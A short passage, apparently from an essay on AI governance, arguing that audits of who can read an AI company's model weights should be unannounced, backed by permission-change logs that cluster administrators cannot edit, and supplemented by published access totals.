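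The auditor should choose the date and the accounts to check, and give the company little warning, because a company can remove permissions before an announced audit and restore them the next day. Logs of permission changes from the preceding months help detect this, provided the cluster's administrators can't edit them. The company can publish totals, such as the number of people who can read its weights, without telling an attacker who those people are.
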